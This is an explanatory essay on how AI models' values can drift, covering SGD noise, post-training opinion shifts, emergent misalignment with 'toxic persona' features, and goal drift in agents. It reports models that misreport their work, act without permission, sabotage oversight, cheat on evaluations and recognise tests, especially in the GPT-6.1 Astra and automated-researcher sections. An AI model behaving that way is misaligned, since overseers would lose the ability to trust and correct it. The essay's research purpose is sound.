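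This suggests another way an untested goal might drift. A model that wants paperclips needs some internal link between its motivation and its representation of paperclips. If training keeps moving that representation, it will also keep correcting the parts of the network that use the representation for tested tasks, such as answering questions about stationery. But training might not correct the link to the motivation, which could end up attached to something slightly different. However, the motivation and the tested tasks might share a link, and training would then correct it for both. These networks are also much simpler than a language model with aims, so the result may not apply to one.

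### Why the walk may have a direction

The random walk above has no preferred direction, because the pushes average zero wherever the parameter is. In real networks this often fails, even when the noise itself is perfectly balanced. A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose its output is $a \times b$, and the right answer in the training data is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Any pair with $ab = 1$ gives the lowest possible average error, for example $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. On a sample with answer $y$, gradient descent changes $a$ by $-rb$ and $b$ by $-ra$, where $r = 2\eta(ab - y)$. Multiplying out gives

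$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - r^2)\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

The sign of $r$ varies randomly from sample to sample, but $r^2$ is never negative, so noise of either sign shrinks the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the gap shrinks by about 0.01% per step and halves in roughly 7,000 steps. Every run that starts from $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ drifts towards $a = b = 1$, although this solution scores no better on the training objective than the others.

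Small changes in the parameters raise the error less at $a = b = 1$ than at any other solution. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a general theory of such movement, where SGD (stochastic gradient descent) means gradient descent on random samples. Li, Wang and Arora picture the solutions with the lowest error as the floor of a valley. Noise keeps pushing the network slightly up the sides, and the slope brings it back. If the valley is wider in one direction, the slope also moves the network slightly that way each time. Researchers call this implicit regularization because it works like an extra term in the training objective, although nobody added one.

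The movement is slow, taking on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps to show up, or about a million when $\eta$ is 0.001. Li and colleagues find that noise in the training answers, as in the example, produces a steady movement towards flatter parts of the valley with no random component. They find a random walk combined with a directed movement when the noise is equally strong in every direction. Strictly, these results hold in the limit of very small steps.

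They also prove that this movement can affect what a model does on new data. In a simple model where only a few of many inputs matter, training with noisy answers can find the right inputs from relatively few examples. Without the noise, training from certain starting points needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the total number of inputs. So solutions that look identical in training can generalise very differently, and noise can consistently favour one of them. If a goal's content varied along the valley floor, noise might push it in the same direction in every copy, though nobody intended the change and perhaps nobody foresaw it.

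Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, observed directed and random movement in the same networks. They wanted to explain why brain cells that respond to particular places gradually change which places they respond to, even when the animal is in familiar surroundings. Their artificial network received the view of an agent moving down a corridor and had to predict the next view. It learned this quickly, and they kept training it for much longer, with noise added to the updates.

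The error stayed about the same, but gradually fewer of the network's units responded to anything, and the responses of those that did became more specific to position. In later training the share of active units also settled, while the places that individual units responded to kept changing. Ratzon and colleagues call this last phase null drift, and it corresponds to a random walk among solutions that are equally good and equally flat.

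They ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. Nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow directed movement. Except for some runs that were too slow to settle, networks with the same settings ended up with the same share of active units. An observer could therefore have predicted how sparse a network's activity would become, but not which unit would respond to which place. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no further change after the error had settled, but Adam, a popular variant, produced the directed change even without added noise. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, is another source of noise that causes drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* reports that this drift strongly resembles drift in the visual cortex of mice.

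In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) calculated the speed of the random part for a network that learns to reproduce its input. They also started more than 10,000 simulated copies from the same solution and trained each on different random samples, which is a direct test of whether identical copies drift apart. The copies stayed near the valley floor but spread out along it. For inputs that vary equally in all $n$ directions, the rate at which the representation of an input turns is

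$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and the average squared angle of the turn after $T$ steps is about $2DT$. Doubling the step size makes the drift eight times as fast, and doubling weight decay makes it about sixteen times as fast. One of the paper's simulations used ten inputs, a step size of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.04. With these settings, the formula implies that the typical turn would reach 57 degrees after about 200 billion steps. The rate depends on the type and size of network, so we can't apply this figure to a language model, but it shows that drift can occur and still be too slow to matter in practice.

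Without weight decay, the drift rate is zero, because the network can reproduce every input exactly and no sample produces an error that would change its weights. Weight decay therefore causes the drift in this model, whereas it limited the drift in the single-parameter example. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the representation of a frequently shown input drifts more slowly than that of a rare one. If something similar held for values, those that training exercised often would drift more slowly than those it exercised rarely.

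### Training the same model a hundred times

We can test more directly what training leaves undetermined by repeating it and changing only the random seed, the number that controls the computer's random choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this with BERT, an early language model, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started with the same BERT parameters and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small final layer that gives the answer.

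The models got between 83.6% and 84.8% of answers right on new examples of the kind used in training, and any two of them gave the same answer about 93% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The worst model got 0% of examples of this type right and the best got 66.2%, where guessing would have given 50%.

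The training data had left open how far a model should rely on word order, and chance decided it. McCoy and colleagues think this probably happened because many solutions do equally well in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training process doesn't determine which of many apparently equally good models will result.

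However, not everything that training leaves untested varies like this. The 100 models were reasonably consistent on five of the second test's six main categories, and on the ordinary test, all 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers trained six types of network, 100 times each, on data that fitted two different rules. Some types settled on the same rule every time, while others strongly preferred one rule in some runs and the second rule in others. A network's design can therefore consistently determine what the training data leaves open, so a goal isn't necessarily random just because training never tests it.

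The BERT experiment is about grammar, and a model that sorts pairs of sentences has few if any aims. It is relevant to values because values have to generalise too. A model's honesty in situations its developers never thought of could vary between runs, as the use of word order did, but we can't tell how much from the 66-point spread. The experiment also shows only how each model first settled on a way of doing the task, whereas value drift would require a settled disposition to change later.

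To test for drift, researchers could copy one finished model many times, train every copy further on the same data in different orders, and regularly ask the copies about situations the data don't cover. If their answers spread out roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, that would suggest a random walk. If the answers all moved the same way, the change would be directed. A spread that levelled off would suggest something like weight decay was limiting it.

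The researchers would need a lot of questions. If a model gives a certain answer half the time, its score on 100 questions will vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, so a 10-point gap between two copies could easily be noise. They would also need to include situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests, since a schemer would otherwise give the answers its developers want.

Xu, Westover and colleagues pose a related question that is closer to Grace's objection. They ask when a behaviour can survive further training if the model never shows it in training situations but often shows it in others. If many copies of the model were trained further and the behaviour faded in all of them, something in training would be removing it systematically. If it survived in some copies and turned into something else in others, with no difference in their training performance, that would be close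 to a goal that training leaves free to vary.

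## Language models whose values shift in post-training

Language models change during post-training in ways their developers did not plan. Researchers can detect such a change in a single training run, but they need to compare several runs to determine whether it was random.

### Where a model's stated opinions come from

A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a question about immigration in many ways, because people on the internet hold many opinions. After post-training, its answers usually vary less. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured when this happens. The researchers started with four models that had not been post-trained, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. They then post-trained the models and saved copies along the way.

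Their measure of a value is the stance a model takes on a topic. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each saved copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated how likely it was that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. The averages give three probabilities for each topic, and the drift magnitude is the change in one of them between two points in training:

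$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

Here $T$ is the topic and $s$ is the stance. If the average probability of a supportive answer on immigration rises from 20% to 35%, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" for any such change, including one the developer wants.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and the chatbot GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificially generated tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

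The difference comes from the training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, whereas 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and the other models also tended to take on the stance of their data. Developers use both datasets mostly to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a by-product, but anyone could have predicted them by counting the stances in the data.

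The next stage is usually preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two popular datasets and concluded that this stage changes values very little. Most of their figures support this. Of the 27 changes they list for one dataset, across three topics, three stances and three algorithms, 21 are no larger than 0.13. However, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca did on immigration. The neutral share also fell on all three topics with all three algorithms, which looks more like a modest directed change than noise.

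Bhatia and colleagues think the effect is small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in length, tone or style, and seldom in the values they express. To test this, they generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it, and always marked the same side as better. When they favoured the supportive answers, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly changed the model in either case, because it penalises departures from the supervised fine-tuned model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

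The opinions from the first stage therefore seem to have lasted because the later data rarely pushed against them or because a penalty discouraged changing them. The opinions themselves had not become hard to change, as they would have if the model were approaching some kind of lock-in.

### Bad advice about cars

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

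*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, with three random seeds per set, and then asked the copies 44 questions on other matters. One was from a user who needed money quickly and wanted ten ideas. A copy trained on wrong car advice started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

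An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. All the sets of wrong advice produced similar levels of misalignment, though subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Insecure code had a weaker effect, which Wang and colleagues attributed to how they had generated the data.

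How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the model, the data and how strict the grading is. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. That experiment used Betley and colleagues' grading, which was more lenient than OpenAI's.

Earlier safety training offered little protection when the model learned by imitating bad answers. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests had a misalignment score of 7% at the start, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. Safety training helped more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons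 in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. It became misaligned, but a version without safety training became much more misaligned.

A score is a single number, which is too little information to specify a villain in any detail. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the model already contained something like a villain and that training only brought it out.

### Characters that the model already knows

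To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. In a technique called steering, researchers add some of that direction while the model runs to make it behave as if the feature were more strongly present, or subtract some for the opposite effect.

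From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, and steered GPT-4o with each of them. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful responds to passages in which morally dubious characters speak, so they named it the toxic persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned copies suppressed such answers. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

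One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters while it learns to predict text, including some who give terrible advice. Training can easily make bad advice about cars more likely by strengthening such a character, but this would also affect the model's advice on other subjects, such as how to get money. Some of the misaligned reasoning models even mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

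Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. By steering single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Models may therefore share this weakness because they were trained on the same kind of story, which would make it a source of common-cause drift.

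Researchers at Anthropic use a simpler method, persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, an automated procedure collects the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

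A developer can monitor how far a model moves in this direction and subtract a multiple of $v$ to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

Monitoring of this kind can detect a problem that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect, but the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at just 5%, when the model still scored 0% for misalignment. They measured only models that had finished training, so the experiment doesn't show how early in a run the feature would rise. A developer would also have to know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues found theirs by starting from misbehaviour they already knew about. But the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that rose most when they looked only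 at activity on the training data, so someone reading through that list might have spotted it.

### Random or only unforeseen

Emergent misalignment came as a surprise, but random drift also has to differ between otherwise identical runs. Suppose a developer trains the same model several times and measures how much some disposition changes in each run $i$:

$$\Delta_i = m + r_i$$

Directed change appears in $m$, which is the same in every run, and random drift appears in $r_i$, which averages zero across runs. If five runs raise the rate of harmful answers by 18, 20, 21, 19 and 22 percentage points, $m$ is 20 and the random part is small. The developer can expect about the same increase from a sixth run and can change the data or add training to offset it. But if five runs change a model's support for some policy by −20, 15, 3, −9 and 11 points, $m$ is zero. No single correction would help,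 and the developer would have to measure and correct each copy separately.

The rate of harmful answers starts near zero, so even random changes in values could only raise it. That every run got worse is therefore weak evidence that the changes weren't random. The controls are more useful. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the same number of examples of correct advice stayed aligned, though noise in training would presumably have moved them too. The misaligned copies' behavior also depended on their training data. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

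In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the step size. They hoped one schedule would produce a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no clear case of this. The largest gap they saw between two such runs shrank as they asked more questions, so much of it was probably measurement noise.

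In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment grew as the training error fell. They could also use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how well its answers would score afterwards.

Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches general malice more easily than malice about a single subject, as measured by efficiency and stability. This resembles the way noise moves a network towards flatter solutions, although the cause may be different. Either way, the training data don't specify how broadly the model should misbehave, but training seems to produce the same breadth each time.

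Correct data can also cause misalignment, which weakens the evidence from controls. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers that people had posted to a chemistry forum. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a few steps of training on harmless human writing made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned. One possible reason is forgetting, where new training partly overwrites earlier safety training. This would still be a directed change, since it would tend to move models back towards their state before post-training. But on two larger sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found a fairly weak average correlation, about 0.3, between the scores of misaligned models and those of the original text predictor, so forgetting is unlikely to be the full explanation.

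The shift may be partly random as well as directed. Three seeds are enough to show that a large effect recurs, but too few to estimate well how much runs differ. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anything from about half to about six times the one observed in three runs. Averages can also hide differences, as when copies of BERT with nearly equal scores handled one type of sentence in completely different ways. So the average level of malice seems to be directed, but it is less clear whether all the details of that malice are directed too.

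### Cheating on tasks and overstepping permission

Developers are more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident than to train a model on deliberately bad advice. This happens when a model finds a way to get a high score without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

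Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models did not show the cartoonish malice seen in the other experiments. One scored 0% on the 44 questions, so a developer who relied on those questions alone would have concluded that nothing was wrong. But models that had learned to cheat deceived people more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona was also more active than before.

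Deception was also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company had designed the model to carry out long tasks with little human help and had planned to release it in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests showed that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. The model had also become less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing it from doing anything unauthorised.

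If this is right, the change had a direction. Training that rewards a model for finishing a job may also reward it for finishing when it should have stopped to ask. But we can't tell from one model whether repeating the same training would have produced the same faults.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for more reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI was still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

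GPT-6.1 Astra did not report its work accurately, and its two successors had a related problem. We would expect this if something in the training kept producing such problems, though the three models may share so much of their training that they hardly count as separate trials. It also shows that a fault can recur without the developer knowing its cause. Recurrence makes a fault easier to study, but somebody still has to find the cause, or a fix that works even when the cause is unknown.

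### Correcting a known fault

A little further training can greatly reduce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%. But the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the general misalignment without fully undoing the original training. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level.

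If a small set of good examples can restore a model's behaviour, a small set of bad ones can presumably spoil it again. Neither the good behaviour nor the bad is locked in while someone can still train the model, so how long its values last depends largely on who can train it and what they want.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct alignment failures. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agents never saw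 the test questions.

For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if a method makes no progress on one of the tests. Closing half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third gives an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. The agents therefore had to look for methods that change the behaviour itself. When they worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

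For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a further test hidden from the agents. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some of the best evidence that such failures are not random, because a method developed on one model would probably not work on another if each had drifted in its own direction.

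The treatments fell far short of fixing the failures completely. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents' best methods still beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

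They also tried a case closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an alignment score that covers only the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

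The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some also built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a confirmed case of cheating. But the cheating monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it might have missed the same things.

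All of this depends on a test that reveals the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could not correct a failure that was unknown or too rare to measure. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who kept training a model might have to repeat the correction.

### Whether these tests measure values

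Even if all of these results are correct, Bhatia and colleagues may have measured a manner of speaking rather than values. For example, the Llama model that became neutral on immigration had imitated GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A shop assistant who has been told not to discuss politics will also give neutral answers, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no political views.

Measured misalignment also depends on the questions asked. Wang and colleagues chose 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues found that an overlapping set from the same source, in its original wording, nearly always produced more misalignment than any others they tried. Their harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99, depending on the questions. A figure such as 40% therefore applies to a particular model answering particular questions, and the rate could be much lower in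 everyday use.

Some measures also fail for mathematical reasons. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, sorts a model's behaviour into five categories and calculates its "ethical entropy":

$$S = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of responses in category $g$. Fadli reports an average entropy of 0.70 for models without much alignment training and 0.12 for models with it, and interprets the lower number as better alignment. But entropy measures how varied the behaviour is, not how good it is. A model whose responses all fell into one harmful category would score 0, the same as a perfectly behaved model, and a model that drifted from mixed behaviour to consistent deception would appear to improve.

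Tests become even less reliable if the model can recognise them. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Correcting such a model until it passes more often might only make it better at recognising tests.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain as a change in wording alone. The toxic persona affects answers to dozens of unrelated questions, so it seems to be more than a collection of verbal habits. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra examined what the model did during a task as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues also checked their methods with Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated situations lasting several turns. If values are what a system in effect aims at, consistent behaviour in many realistic situations is about the best evidence of them available. If a misaligned model acts like a villain whenever it has the chance, it makes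 little difference to the people affected whether it is only playing a part.

Even good behavioural tests cover only what someone thought to test. A developer can use them to find that a fault such as deception shifts in a consistent direction, and to correct it, while an untested disposition shifts differently in every copy. The developer could then bring all the copies to the same score on all ten failures and still not know whether they would act alike if they had real power.

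## Agents that go on learning after release

An agent that buys parts for a factory has to learn which suppliers deliver late and drop rules of thumb that have stopped working. Training before release can't teach it all of this. If the agent's values are made of the same heuristics it keeps revising, some revisions may change its values too. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a basic reason why an AGI's goals might drift.

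### How learning a fact can move a value

For a neural network we can write this down. Let $f$ be the strength of one disposition, such as the probability that the agent tells a customer about a defect. Suppose the agent then learns an unrelated fact, such as a supplier's new delivery time, through one step of gradient descent on the loss $L$. If the step is small, the disposition changes by about

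$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla L$$

The dot means that we multiply the two slopes for each parameter and add up the results. If the fact and the disposition depend on entirely different parameters, as in an agent with a separate goal file, every product is zero and the disposition does not change. If they share parameters, the sum will usually not be exactly zero. In a made-up network with three parameters, let the slopes of the loss be 2, −1 and 0, and those of the disposition 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The sum is then 0.5, and with a step size of 0.01 the agent becomes half a percentage point less likely to mention the defect.

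One such step hardly matters, but the agent will learn thousands of facts. If each fact moves the disposition by half a point, and up and down are equally likely, the typical net change after 1,000 facts is about 16 points. If every fact moves it down, an agent that started by mentioning every defect will mention none after 200 facts. So drift depends heavily on whether the side effects of learning are all in the same direction.

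Hunger and ageing change people's values because people have bodies. There is no reason to expect these causes of drift in an AI system unless someone built it by copying a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues list unnecessary value drift as a drawback of doing that. Social pressure and new arguments are harder to rule out, because an agent that works with people has to read what they write, and some of them will tell it that its priorities are wrong.

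### When a means becomes an end

Learning can also lead an agent to pursue for its own sake something it once pursued only as a means, which researchers call intrinsification. For example, people save money to buy things, and some keep saving long after there is nothing more they want to buy.

Suppose an agent runs a pharmacy's storeroom and gets a reward of 1 whenever a patient receives a medicine on time. It keeps an estimate $v$ of how well each way of working pays. After each delivery, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward $r$ it has just received:

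$$v_{\text{new}} = v + 0.1\,(r - v)$$

At first the suppliers are slow, so full shelves work every time, and after 20 deliveries the estimate for full shelves rises from 0 to 0.88. The agent tries low stocks a few times, but patients often have to wait, and that estimate ends up at 0.2. Then the suppliers speed up. Low stocks would now earn 1 every time, while full shelves earn only 0.7 on average because some medicines expire. The estimate for full shelves falls towards 0.7 but stays above 0.2. An agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate will therefore never try low stocks again, and never find out they have become the better choice.

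So far the agent only has an outdated belief, which its owner could correct by making it try low stocks for a while. Full shelves would have become an end in themselves if the agent kept filling them despite knowing that they no longer helped patients, or if it turned patients away to keep them full. In a network with no clear boundary between beliefs and aims, an outdated belief might gradually turn into an aim. Intrinsification would probably move many agents' aims in the same direction rather than at random, because money, supplies and influence are useful in almost any job and many agents would learn to seek them.

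### Drift that a restart undoes

Before each action, an agent built on a language model reads its context, which contains its standing instructions, the messages it has received and a record of its actions so far. A long context can cause the agent to stray from its instructions. Restarting the model with an empty context undoes this, but it would not undo a change to the model's parameters.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested drift of the first kind by having four language models manage a fund's shares in a simulated market. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from staff and investors then argued for the other aim, though they never directly ordered the agent to switch. The drift score compares the share of its budget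 that the agent spent in line with its instructions with and without this pressure:

$$D = \phi_{\text{without pressure}} - \phi_{\text{with pressure}}$$

The drift score is the drop in the share an agent spends correctly when it is under pressure, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. Agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent in a few extra sentences of instructions that its assigned goal was its only goal greatly reduced drift in all four models.

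Arike and colleagues score any movement towards the assigned goal as zero. If pressure had no effect, and chance moved half the runs 0.1 away from the goal and half 0.1 towards it, the average score would be 0.05. Small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift, but a score of 0.93 must reflect a real shift away from the goal.

In another experiment, the agents had to make money first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Arike and colleagues meant this as an early test of intrinsification. The longer an agent spent making money, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of money-making. Agents were also more likely to hold on to shares in polluting companies than to buy new ones.

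The agents that drifted may not have come to value money for its own sake. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for a simpler explanation, that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with random strings of characters, drift scores still rose with the number of examples. When they filled the same amount of context with one repeated token (a word or part of a word), most scores stayed much lower. An agent can continue a series of random strings without valuing them, so an agent that keeps buying oil shares may not value profit either. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The models were also from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later ones.

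These agents could be pushed towards either aim, but perhaps more easily towards cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether that came from the models' preferences or from differences between the two sets of messages. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for such preferences in a more realistic setting. They gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction told the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and its counterpart told it to keep them out for security. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction. Saebo and colleagues ran each version ten times with GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

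GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy much more readily than instructions that protected them. The clearest case was GPT-5 mini with an instruction to put efficiency before security. When code comments contained arguments for security, it broke this instruction more and more often, reaching 100% of the time by the ninth request. It hardly ever drifted from security towards efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy in response to complaints in the code comments that removing personal details made the data less useful, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

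Some violations may have been accidental. Saebo and colleagues detected them by searching the code for fixed pieces of text, so an agent that left out a required security check by mistake would count as breaking its instruction. They also used a language model to look for deliberate violations only. This second check confirmed GPT-5 mini's shift towards security, but not some of the violations that occurred without pressure.

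### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many agents save notes and load them into the context next time. A restart then changes little unless somebody also deletes the notes, so the drift can last even though the parameters never change.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had language models play 1,238 people based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Pairs of characters discussed topics such as the retirement age, and each character had about six conversations. After every conversation, the model updated the character's memory, including whether the character intended to revise its values. Another language model then judged which values each character had expressed. On the strict measure, values drifted in 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o, 3.9% of those played by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.4% of those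 played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small model with public parameters.

The method probably understates drift somewhat, because it compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. A bigger problem than drift was that more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values even in the first two conversations. Across all three models, characters tended to end up with traditional values and a strong concern for economic and physical security. Only 10.3% of characters were assigned this combination, but at the end the judge found it in 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Much of this gap probably existed before the characters had much to remember, so comparing only the assigned and final values could overstate drift.

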